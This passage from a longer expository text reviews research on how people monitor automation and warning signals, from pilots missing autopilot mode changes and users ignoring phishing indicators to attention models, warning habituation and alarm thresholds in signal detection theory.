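A typical airliner has about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and height, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). The flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations on each pilot's main screen, shows which modes are active and which are waiting to take over. The same screen shows airspeed, altitude and the aircraft's attitude. On Boeing's airliners, a green box appears briefly around an abbreviation when it changes.

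Pilots select modes on a panel that shows what they asked for, while a separate display, the annunciator, shows what the system is doing. The two can differ because the system makes many mode changes itself. In the Boeing presentation *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000) lists the separation of the two displays as a possible cause of poor monitoring.

Rosenkrans describes two crews who missed a mode change. In 2007, a Boeing 737 was turning to a new heading when it hit turbulence from the aircraft ahead and dropped out of the mode that would have stopped the turn at that heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course. On a DC-9, the first officer was cleaning the controls with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. Light turbulence hid the slow climb until an altitude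 alert sounded, after the plane had risen 250 feet.

Pilots also missed the consequences of mode changes in a 1995 simulator study that Rosenkrans cites. Researchers changed the vertical mode without any command from the pilot. The annunciator displayed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

### Twenty pilots and three false modes

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye tracking to find out where pilots look. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles, which took about an hour. Three times during the flight, the researchers replaced an abbreviation on the annunciator with one that made no sense at that stage and left it there for several minutes, while the aircraft went on flying as before.

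The false abbreviations appeared 60 times, three times for each pilot. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report that pilots looked at them in 31 cases and said something was wrong in only one. The researchers suggest that the pilots either looked without taking in the abbreviation or did not understand the modes well enough to see the problem. A pilot could also have noticed the strange mode but ignored it because the aircraft was doing what it should. That pilot would have been right about the aircraft, but the strange mode would still have been worth mentioning.

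Another part of the flight tested a mode that the system had really entered. When the pilots typed in a new cruising altitude, the autopilot switched to VNAV ALT mode, in which the aircraft holds its altitude and does not start down at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. In VNAV PTH, the mode the pilots needed, it descends by itself. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH before the descent was due. Nine of the others had looked at the VNAV ALT abbreviation but did nothing about it. The remaining seven either had not looked at it or had no eye-tracking data for that period.

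These pilots could not have told in time which mode the aircraft was in by watching it, because it flies level in cruise in either mode. The mode also determines what the aircraft will do next, which its current altitude and speed do not show.

### How many mode changes pilots miss

The pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the annunciator, according to *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their glances at it lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the same screen. In an hour's flight, they would look at it for about 90 seconds in total, or once every 16 seconds on average.

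This sounds frequent enough to catch most mode changes. But if the glances came at random, the chance that none of them fell within 20 seconds of a change would be:

chance of no glance = e^(−20/16) ≈ 29%

The real pilots missed slightly more than that.

| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Made by the pilot | 34% |
| Made by the system, and expected | 31% |
| Made by the system, and less expected | 40% |

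So the pilots seem to have been no more likely to look at the annunciator just after a change than at any other time, despite the green box. The comparison is rough, because pilots look at modes more often in some parts of a flight than in others. Some pilots may also have known the mode without looking, especially if they had just selected it. Mumaw and Billman warn that eye tracking can underestimate awareness for this reason. Still, selecting a mode does not guarantee that the system has entered it.

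Björklund and colleagues (2006) found much the same in complete crews. Six crews each flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London twice, with the pilots exchanging roles. In eye-tracking data for 418 mode changes, pilots did not look at 40% of the changes within 20 seconds. The pilot flying checked 56% of them and the other pilot 65%. If the two pilots' lapses were independent, both would miss about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). The true figure is probably higher, because a radio call or an unexpected problem can distract both pilots at once.

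Crews were supposed to look at each new mode and then call it out, so that both pilots knew about it. They called out only 146 of the 521 mode changes in the experiment. In 114 of those 146 cases, the pilot spoke before looking at the annunciator, presumably announcing the mode they expected. Calling out a mode before checking it defeats the purpose of the procedure, because a wrong call-out would mislead the other pilot too.

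Rosenkrans also quotes a Boeing estimate that pilots fail to detect 30% to 40% of mode changes. The estimate probably comes from the 747 study, since Mumaw worked on that study and co-wrote the paper with the estimate, and the range closely matches the percentages in the table. If so, the estimate does not independently confirm the study's results, and "undetected" means only that the pilot did not look at the annunciator within 20 seconds. But Sarter reports that pilots who had not looked by then tended to miss the change altogether.

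Other studies have found that pilots look at the annunciator more often. Dill and Young (2015) tested ten airline crews on simulated approaches, some with equipment failures or unexpected weather. The pilot flying looked at the annunciator about every 9.5 seconds, and the other pilot about every 4.1 seconds. Pilots on approach have good reason to check their modes, since they are close to the ground and have little time to correct a mistake. The 747 study covered a whole flight, including long uneventful periods.

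### Four different failures

According to *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots who want to keep track of automation must know where to find the relevant information, pay attention to it, interpret it correctly, and combine it with what they know about the system and the planned flight. A pilot can fail at any of these steps, so one who misses a mode may have looked at the right information.

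Some pilots do not see the indicator. These could include the seven who may never have looked at VNAV ALT and many of those who missed mode changes. People can also open a reading and fail to take it in, as the students in the life-support experiments did.

Others see an indicator but do not understand what it implies. The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT may have read it correctly and still expected the aircraft to descend by itself. Boeing's research found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan. Mumaw says that pilots moving to a new aircraft learned only the basics of its automation and had to learn the rest on the job. That was difficult because the automation gave little feedback and its behaviour could seem inconsistent.

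A person can also see and understand an indicator but not believe it. *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* does not list disbelief among the steps, perhaps because pilots seldom have reason to doubt the annunciator. Eye tracking cannot detect disbelief, since a pilot who dismisses an abbreviation may look at it the same way as one who accepts it.

Finally, people may have a more familiar cue that seems to answer their question. A pilot can see from the altimeter whether the aircraft is climbing, and so has no obvious need to read the mode. Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked them what their instruments had been showing. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed, engine power and position quite accurately. They knew whether a mode was engaged but often could not say which one.

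These failures call for different remedies. A more noticeable display can help people who don't see the indicator, but it won't help those who don't know what the indicator means or don't believe it is right. It also may not help people who think they already have the answer from somewhere else.

### Judging a website by its looks

Phishing sites imitate the websites of banks and other companies to collect people's passwords. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006) tested browser toolbars meant to expose these sites. They asked participants to pay attention to the toolbar, but many did not look at it. Others saw its warnings but explained them away because the page looked right.

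*Why Phishing Works* (2006) describes a similar test with 22 people. Fifteen of them continued without hesitation past pop-up warnings about fraudulent certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. Such a warning is quick to read, but a person who does not know what a certificate is cannot judge how serious the problem might be.

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested how obvious a sign has to be before people act on it. The 67 participants, all customers of one bank, logged in to the bank's website several times, supposedly to look up information such as the date of their last statement. Some used their own accounts, and others role-played customers with invented accounts.

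The researchers made the site look less secure at each of three logins. First they removed the padlock and the letters "https", which show that a connection is encrypted. Then they also removed the personal image, which the customer had chosen and the bank displayed to show that its site was genuine. They replaced it with a notice saying that the bank was upgrading the feature, with "maintenance" misspelt. Finally they showed a full-page browser warning that advised customers not to continue.

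| Sign of an insecure site | All who entered their password | Those using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal image | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

No participant mentioned the missing padlock when asked about difficulties with the task. Three mentioned such signs later, when explaining their response to something else, so at least a few knew the signs existed. But a missing padlock gives people nothing to notice unless they are already looking for a padlock, and a participant who wanted to look up a statement had no particular reason to look for one.

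The missing image should have been easier to notice, because it normally appeared just above the box where customers typed their password. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. But the notice, which a real attacker could also have written, gave an innocent explanation, and customers who believed it could see that the image was missing without suspecting an attack.

The full-page warning appears to have worked better, but the experiment can't establish how much better. Everyone saw the three signs in the same order, so some participants may have been suspicious before they reached the warning. People who used their own accounts were also more careful than those who played a role. After the warning, 8 of 22 entered their password, compared with 22 of 35 role-players. The checking rule would predict this difference, since role-players had no money to lose.

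Lee and Bauer object that Schechter's participants were students in a classroom who had to complete their tasks. Six of the 67 were not students, but the rest of the objection is reasonable. People in a university study may assume that the organisers will not let anyone steal their money. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images* reports a later experiment in which 482 people used a simulated banking site online over several days. About 73% still entered their password when the security image was missing, compared with 92% of Schechter's participants who used their own accounts. These later participants may have been less careful because the bank was not real.

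Browsers also used to display a website owner's legal name next to the web address if the owner had passed a stricter identity check. In a large field experiment, Thompson and colleagues (2019) removed the name for some users of Google's Chrome browser and found that most measures of their behaviour did not change. Later that year, Chrome and Firefox moved the name from the address bar to a panel that users have to open. In 2023 Chrome also replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon.

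Another problem was that the padlock showed only that the connection was encrypted, and phishing sites can encrypt their connections too. A person who thought the padlock meant a site was honest could therefore be worse off than someone who had never noticed it.

### Voices and lights at home

Owners of smart speakers often have even less information to judge by. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa can run apps called skills, which other companies write and operate on their own servers. Major, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, asked 237 people about recordings of conversations with the assistant. In one recording, a skill asked for the user's name before telling a bedtime story, and participants had to say who now knew the name. The right answer was both Amazon and the company behind the skill.

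Most participants did not know that other companies could write skills. Even after the researchers explained this, participants often could not tell outside skills from Amazon's own. At the time, users could not have told them apart by paying closer attention to the speaker, because every skill spoke in the same voice and the coloured light showed the state of the device but not which skill was running.

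People who used Alexa more often were more likely to mistake a third-party skill for one of Amazon's. Perhaps frequent use had led them to assume that everything they heard came from a single assistant. If so, it had strengthened a mistaken belief without giving them evidence against it.

Alexa did identify outside companies when users went to an app or website to give a skill permission to use their personal data. *Do Users Really Know Alexa?* (Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 124 users about these requests. Many understood what it meant to share an address or phone number, mostly because they had seen similar requests from apps on their phones. But 71% thought Amazon was asking for the permission, and because they trusted Amazon, they thought the skills were safe.

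Their preference for a company they knew was reasonable, but they had misunderstood what Amazon checked. Amazon reviewed skills before publication but did not require developers to submit their source code, and developers could later change what a skill did. Once users had given permission, the skill did not have to ask again, so those who misunderstood the request at installation had no later reminder of who was receiving their data.

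Users may not understand a signal even when they can see it. In tests, people correctly identified the light signals on smart speakers only 34% to 37% of the time. The colours and patterns are hard to interpret without learning them first, and users can usually tell from the speaker's spoken answer whether it has heard them.

A webcam has a much simpler indicator, a light that shows the camera is on. Portnoff and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, found that only 45% of people noticed the light while working on the computer, and only 5% noticed it while working on paper in front of the computer. The light's meaning is fairly easy to guess, so most of the others probably didn't see it. They couldn't rely on the computer's behaviour either, because a computer can run normally while somebody records its owner.

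### When behaviour is the better guide

What people see happening is sometimes better evidence than the indicator. In the 747 experiment, it was right to go by the aircraft's behaviour rather than the false modes. On the Royal Majesty, the lights of Nantucket were better evidence of the ship's position than the electronic map. People also have good reason to give less weight to an indicator that has often been wrong, although this can lead them to ignore it when it is right.

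Attackers can also forge an indicator. The personal images in the bank experiment were meant to expose false websites, but an attacker who relays messages between the customer and the bank can obtain the right image and display it. Several companies had told customers that it was safe to enter a password if they saw their personal image. One of Schechter's participants ignored the browser's warning partly because he saw the correct image on the page.

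What a person sees happening is a good guide only if the fault or the attacker cannot distort it. An altimeter still reads correctly when the autopilot is in the wrong mode, so a pilot can use it to check what the autopilot is doing. But an attacker who forges a web page controls its colours, logo and wording, so its appearance is no evidence that it is genuine. The address bar is better evidence because the browser controls it, even though most people find the page easier to judge.

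Readings that pilots think of as raw data can also depend on a setting. An altimeter works out height from air pressure, and the crew has to enter the local pressure before landing. Mumaw and colleagues describe a pilot who enters 30.22 inches of mercury instead of 29.22. The aircraft is then about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows, and watching the altimeter more closely will only confirm the wrong height. A skilled crew can catch the error by following weather reports during the flight and estimating the right pressure beforehand.

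A second instrument can help if it does not share the fault. Van Dijk and colleagues (2011) showed six Airbus crews airspeeds that slowly diverged between the captain's and first officer's screens. Either screen alone would have looked normal, but crews who spent more time comparing the two found the problem sooner.

The other limitation of judging by behaviour is that a pilot who waits for the aircraft to do something wrong may not have time to correct it. The DC-9 crew had time because the altitude alert sounded before the aircraft had climbed far. The pilots of an Airbus A320 that crashed in France in 1992 had too little time. They had unintentionally commanded a very steep descent because they believed the autopilot was in a different vertical mode.

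Skilled pilots work out in advance what they expect to see, then check both the mode and the aircraft's behaviour against it. Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten highly experienced airline pilots about difficult situations, including one in which a controller keeps the aircraft high for too long. When the descent starts, the crew expects one vertical mode, then another as the aircraft gets back to its planned path. The pilots watch for those modes on the annunciator and also check that the aircraft is getting closer to the path quickly enough. Either check could reveal a problem that the other would miss.

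Some pilots watch more closely when they expect the automation to make mistakes. One told AeroSafety World (2010) that he treated it "like a bad copilot" during mode changes and watched everything the aircraft did. This habit is sensible when a wrong mode quickly makes the aircraft behave wrongly, but it would not have helped the 747 pilots during cruise.

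## Where a signal is placed and how strongly it draws attention

The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty displayed its failure in a few small letters, in a room behind the officer on watch. Designers and researchers have tried moving such signals to where people look and making them brighter, louder or harder to bypass. Some of these changes made people much more likely to notice a signal, but others made little difference even though they put the signal directly in front of people.

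### What draws the eye

Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where people look when many displays compete for their attention, as in a cockpit. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the formula as:

P = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

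P is the probability that a person looks at a particular area. The capital letters stand for properties of the area, and the small letters are weights for how much each property matters. Salience (S) is how strongly an event there attracts the eye. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head to the area, and is the only term that lowers P. Expectancy (EX) is how often something changes there, the same idea as bandwidth in Senders's experiments with dials. Value (V) is how much the information matters to the person's tasks, or how serious it would be to miss it.

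Gore and colleagues built the model into MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates a pilot at work, so they had to give each of these terms a number. Salience runs from 1, for a change that adds no brightness, to 4, for flashing. Effort is the angle between the area and where the pilot is looking, divided by 90 degrees and capped at 1. Expectancy runs from 0 to 1. For value, the program multiplies the importance of each task by the area's relevance to it and adds the results. For example, the front window might have a relevance of 0.6 to avoiding a collision, which has an importance of 0.8, and a relevance of 0.1 to holding speed and heading, which has an importance of 0.2. The window's value would then be 0.5 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1).

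Suppose a person presses a button to change a system's mode, and the system enters a different mode from the one they wanted. A short code shows the actual mode. The table compares placing this code in the corner of the console, 45 degrees from the button, with placing it 4.5 degrees from the button. The numbers are invented. All the weights are 1, and salience is divided by 4 to put it on the same scale as the other terms.

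| Signal | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the corner | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Code beside the button | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Flashing code in the corner | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Code beside the button, seen by a user who expects no surprises | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Some scores are above 1, so they measure relative attraction, not probability. The code draws more attention when it is moved beside the button, and even more when it flashes in the corner. But the last user has never seen the system enter a wrong mode, expects nothing new from the code and thinks it hardly matters. For that user, the code beside the button draws less attention than the corner code did for the first user. Because the terms are added together, low expectancy and value can cancel out the benefit of a better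 position, depending on the weights.

MIDAS treats salience as a property of events, so a display is salient only while it flashes or changes. The letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver changed on the first afternoon and then stayed the same, so there was no change that could attract the eye of an officer who came on watch the next evening.

### How well the model predicts what people miss

Wickens and Sebok report that the model's predictions of where pilots would look in an automated 747 cockpit correlated at 0.85 with where they did look. An extended version, N-SEEV, predicts whether people will notice a particular event. It simulates an eye that moves twice a second, and counts the event as missed if the eye has not reached it within 7.5 seconds. Its predictions of how quickly and how often pilots noticed changes on a simulated mode display correlated above 0.95 with the results, but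 this is less impressive than it looks because the researchers adjusted the model's settings to fit those results.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) gave the model a harder test in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*. They pooled 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators encountered unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. The pilots missed 32% of these events on average.

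| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first surprise | Missed when it came later |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

After one surprise, pilots were much better at spotting events outside but no better at spotting them on their instruments. The researchers had not expected this and suspected that the underlying studies differed in other ways.

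N-SEEV's predictions for six conditions had a correlation of 0.73 with the miss rates, and each was within 14 percentage points. With only six conditions, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also chose the 7.5-second limit partly because it best matched these miss rates. So the model is a reasonable guide to which of two designs people are more likely to overlook, but a designer should not rely on its exact percentages.

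Wickens and colleagues regard the missed events as examples of change blindness, the failure to notice a change even when it is fairly large. A change normally produces a flicker or movement that draws the eye, but people may not see it if they are blinking, moving their eyes or looking elsewhere at the time. They can then discover the change only by comparing the display with their memory of how it looked before, which is seldom detailed enough. People are most likely to miss changes that are unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze, as changes to a mode code often are when the system makes them by itself.

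People rely heavily on peripheral vision to divide their attention among signals. In one experiment, 33 people watched dials, and the experimenters blocked their peripheral vision in half of the trials. In those trials, the participants no longer divided their attention effectively. With a full view, they could apparently tell from the edge of their vision which pointers were moving fast.

### In the centre of the screen and still missed

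Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested whether people missed the failures of the automated engine monitor in the 1993 experiments only because it was off to one side. They moved the monitor to the centre and had 12 people who were not pilots do the same three tasks as before, in four 30-minute sessions over two days. For six participants, the automation always caught 87.5% of malfunctions. For the other six, it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%.

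As before, people monitored the automation poorly when its reliability was constant, but not when it alternated. Singh and colleagues concluded that a central position cannot prevent this kind of failure. They could not rule out that it helped somewhat, because each group had only six people and nobody used the old layout for comparison.

In the same year, Duley and colleagues laid the automated display over the tracking task, so that people who watched the moving target were also looking at the gauges. The overlay almost eliminated effort in the SEEV model's sense, but people still missed failures. This suggests that people can fail to attend to something in their line of sight because another task in the same place occupies them.

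Aircraft designers have run into the same difficulty with head-up displays, which project flight information onto glass in front of pilots so they can read it while facing outside. In data pooled by Wickens and colleagues, pilots missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window when they had a head-up display and 27% when they did not. The effect of the head-up display may be larger than this difference, because some of the pilots without one were using a "highway in the sky", a picture of the planned route on the instrument panel that draws the eyes down and would have made them miss more outside. Among pilots facing their first surprise outside the window, 55% of those with the highway missed it, compared with 33% of those without.

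*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports another experiment on whether a display's position can improve performance. Eleven pilots tracked a target, monitored a system and acquired targets. The experimenters automated target acquisition, then moved its display close to the monitoring display, which served a similar purpose, far from it, or to a neutral position. Automation improved the pilots' performance on the other tasks, but placing the two displays close together did not bring the expected benefit.

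### Putting the mode next to what it controls

That experiment drew on the proximity compatibility principle, a common rule of display design that Wickens and Carswell set out in 1995. If people must combine pieces of information, designers should place them close together or merge them into one display, but they should set apart any information that people must read by itself, because anything next to it is clutter.

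The mode abbreviations on the usual airliner display are poorly placed, as Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*. The abbreviations are in a strip at the top, away from the speed and altitude that the modes control. To find out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed, the pilot of a Boeing 777 first reads the thrust mode and works out whether it controls speed, since the automatic throttle can be engaged without doing so. If the throttle isn't controlling speed, the pilot has to read and interpret the vertical mode, because the autopilot can also control speed by raising or lowering the nose. Finally, the pilot checks that the autopilot is on.

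Their alternative design puts a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation controls it. Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience watched recordings of an approach to Gatwick in which the modes changed unexpectedly. With the green borders, they made more but shorter fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) and reported less mental demand. The design is promising because pilots already look at the airspeed, but these measures don't show whether pilots would catch more wrong modes while flying.

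An earlier experiment tested a move much like the one in the worked example. Li, White and colleagues (2016), in *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*, moved the mode display to the glareshield, the ledge below the windscreen, beside the panel where pilots select modes. The researchers, rather than the participants, changed the modes with a switch, and participants had to call out each change they noticed. Twenty-five pilots and engineers flew a 747 simulator down the last few miles of an approach, and 19 of them produced usable eye-tracking data.

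People looked at the display about equally often in both positions, averaging 17.3 fixations on the glareshield and 16.4 in the usual place. Their fixations were shorter on the glareshield (279 milliseconds versus 337) and their pupils were smaller, which the researchers took as a sign of lower workload. The paper reports the difference in fixation length as significant in one passage but reports no significant effect of position in another. With only nine people in one group and ten in the other, and large variation within each, the difference in fixation length could easily be due to chance.

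A shorter look is also not clearly a better one. In the life-support experiments, only the students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis looked longer at each reading than they usually did. A brief fixation may mean that the code was easy to read or that the person hardly took it in. The experimenters also noticed that some participants called out mode changes correctly although they had scarcely looked at the display, perhaps because they saw the changes out of the corner of the eye.

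### Signals at the edge of vision and on the wrist

Some designs use this ability. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two experiments in which instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator and had to report mode changes they had not commanded. In the first, by Nikolic and Sarter, some pilots had the standard mode display, while others had a more conspicuous version or a strip of light across the bottom of both screens. In the second, by Sklar and Sarter, a small device vibrated against the pilot's wrist when the mode changed.

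Both kinds of cue helped pilots detect more changes, and neither made them worse at flying the planned path or spotting other aircraft. Vibration worked better than light. When the pilots were busiest, those with the vibrating wrist device still detected nearly every change, while those with the visual cues missed many. A follow-up experiment suggested one reason. A light that comes on at the edge of vision is much less noticeable against a moving background with similar colours, which most modern cockpit screens have.

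The cues could also convey a little about what had changed. The visual cues used two colours, and the vibration came on either the inner or the outer side of the wrist. Pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes with the visual cues and seven of 168 with vibration. But they had only two kinds of change to tell apart, while a real airliner has about 25 modes. *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, by Hameed, Ferris and colleagues, tested with 30 participants how much people can learn from such cues before they turn away from what they are doing.

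A vibration on the wrist is hard to miss wherever the pilot is looking, so effort drops out of the SEEV formula. The test conditions also favoured the vibration, because the pilots knew that unexpected mode changes were coming and that they were supposed to report them, and few other things in the simulator touched them. If every system in a cockpit vibrated, each vibration would stand out less.

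### Signals that say something new at the right moment

People are more likely to look at an indicator if it regularly gives them information they need. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its judgement.

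Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. The display let them trust the aid more at some moments than at others, which Lee and See call higher temporal specificity. The experiment does not separate the effects of the display's prominence and its content, but content is the more likely cause, since pilots would have learned nothing new from a figure for overall reliability, however bright it was.

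Updating an indicator is not always enough. In Okamura and Yamada's *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), 70 people used a simulated drone to look for potholes at 24 points along a road. At each point they could inspect the road themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a thunderstorm, while people inspecting by hand were right about 79% of the time. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

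After repeatedly making the worse choice, some participants also saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" as soon as they pressed the button. The table shows how often people who started in good weather chose to inspect the road themselves.

| Group | Good weather | Thunderstorm | Good weather again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Indicator and message | 19% | 50% | 22% |

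The indicator alone hardly changed what people did, even though the storm also darkened the whole screen. With the message, they switched to manual inspection much more often, but they still chose the drone half the time in the storm, when it was no more accurate than chance. Based on the accuracy figures, people should have been right about 65% of the time in the storm with the message and 58% without it, compared with 79% if they had inspected every point themselves.

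People who started in the storm with only the indicator did adjust how often they checked. They inspected 46% of points by hand at first, 32% when the weather improved and 63% when the storm returned. Perhaps they learned from the indicator's early poor reliability that it was worth watching. The message was conspicuous, but it also gave people feedback that they had chosen badly. Many systems can't give such advice because they can't work out when their user would do better.

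### Warnings that block the way

The message about the drone appeared after people had chosen, whereas a browser warning can stop people before they go further. Egelman (2007) distinguished active indicators, which interrupt what a person is doing and force a decision, from passive ones, which only appear. The toolbars in the experiment by Wu and colleagues were passive, and many people overlooked them or explained them away.

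*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared active and passive warnings. The researchers sent imitation phishing emails to sixty people who had come to a laboratory for what they thought was a study of online shopping, and 97% fell for at least one. Of those who then saw an active warning, 79% heeded it. Only 13% heeded the passive warning, according to CybSafe's summary of the paper, which was not significantly different from having no warning.

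An active warning is more salient than a passive one. It also covers the forged page, so a familiar logo cannot reassure the person, and it takes an extra step to get past, whereas a person can ignore a passive warning by doing nothing. The experiment therefore supports blocking the page, but it does not show that salience alone would have had the same effect.

People may respond differently to warnings outside the laboratory. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports data on more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during ordinary browsing. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. Users stopped at most of these warnings, contrary to the common view that people ignore them. The figures don't show how often users made the right decision,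 since some who continued will have had good reason to think the site was safe.

Chrome users were much more likely than Firefox users to continue past warnings about insecure connections, and Google's researchers tried to learn why. Their main goal was to help people understand the threat, and they reported that they failed. But when they used visual design to steer people toward the safe choice, the share who followed the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points, and Google adopted the design in Chrome 37. A warning can evidently change what people do without helping them understand why they should do it. That is useful when the warning is right, but people who don't understand a warning can't tell if it is wrong.

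Prominent advice carries a similar risk. In a visual search task with an augmented-reality headset, arrows and a small map helped people find targets faster and more accurately than a picture of the target did. The few times the cues were wrong, people followed the most effective cue more blindly and looked less carefully at the images.

### What repetition does to a warning

Even a warning that blocks the screen becomes less effective if people see it often. This weakening of response with repetition is called habituation. It happens in very simple animals as well as in people, and it does not require anyone to decide that the signal is unimportant. It differs from losing trust in an alarm that has been wrong, because people can habituate to warnings that are always correct.

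In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the parts of the brain that process vision fell sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further with more repetitions. It fell much less when the warning looked different each time.

Lower brain activity does not prove that people were ignoring the warnings, because the brain may simply need less effort to recognise something familiar. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) therefore also tested behaviour. First, brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week showed that attention to the warnings declined, though it partly recovered overnight. Then, in a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested.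 They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

These results suggest that designers should save their most intrusive signals for rare and serious events. Changing a warning's appearance helps, but it has a drawback in places such as cockpits, where operators need to recognise a signal at once. If a red light became a blue triangle, a pilot who had learned what the light meant would have to work out the meaning again.

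### A glance never made and a glance without thought

Better placement can get people to look at a signal, but it does little to make them take it in or understand it. In the 747 experiment, pilots looked at 31 of the 60 false modes and reported one. At that rate, they would have reported only about two even if better placement had made them look at all 60.

The same calculation gives a slightly better result for the real mode, VNAV ALT. Four of the 20 pilots dealt with it, and nine looked at it without acting. If the four had seen it, and the remaining seven had looked and done as well as these 13, about two more pilots would have corrected the mode, making six out of 20. The other 14 would have needed to know that the aircraft would not descend by itself in VNAV ALT, or to stop and think about it at the time.

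A vibration or a blocked page may do somewhat better than these figures suggest, because it also makes people stop what they are doing, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. The pilots in the vibration experiments had to report that a mode had changed, which is easier than working out what the aircraft would do half an hour later.

The officers of the Royal Majesty knew what the receiver's letters meant but said they had not seen them, so a repeater on the bridge console might well have prevented the grounding. The external alarm, which the installer never connected, might have prevented it too. But that alarm would probably also have sounded at every brief loss of reception, and the officers might have learned to silence it without looking at the receiver.

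## How false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

An alarm that often sounds when nothing is wrong gives people a reason to stop responding to it. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Unlike habituation, it depends on what people have learned about the alarm's accuracy. Designers could prevent most false alarms by making alarms harder to trigger, but the alarms would then miss more real dangers.

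### Where to set the threshold

A simple alarm measures something, such as the amount of smoke in the air, and sounds when the reading passes a threshold. Burnt toast can give a high reading and a smouldering fire a low one, so any threshold leads to some errors. The alarm can sound when there is danger (a hit) or when there is none (a false alarm), and it can stay silent when there is danger (a miss) or when there is none (a correct rejection).

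Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, treats the readings from safe and dangerous cases as two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the alarm's sensitivity, written d′. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the peak for safe cases, then:

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

hit rate = Φ(d′ − t)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its peak. Lowering the alarm threshold, t, raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. To catch more dangers without more false alarms, designers have to increase d′, the separation between the signals for danger and safety, for instance with a better sensor.

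The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the danger is. Suppose a danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and an alarm sounds in 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 cases, it sounds in 95 of the 100 dangerous cases and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. The table shows what happens if the designers raise the threshold on the same alarm, which has a d′ of about 3.3.

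| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 83 | 17 | 999 | 7.7% |
| High | 58 | 42 | 100 | 37% |

Even with the high threshold, most alarms are false, and 42 of the 100 dangers trigger no alarm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), note that designers typically choose a low threshold because they assume misses are worse than false alarms.

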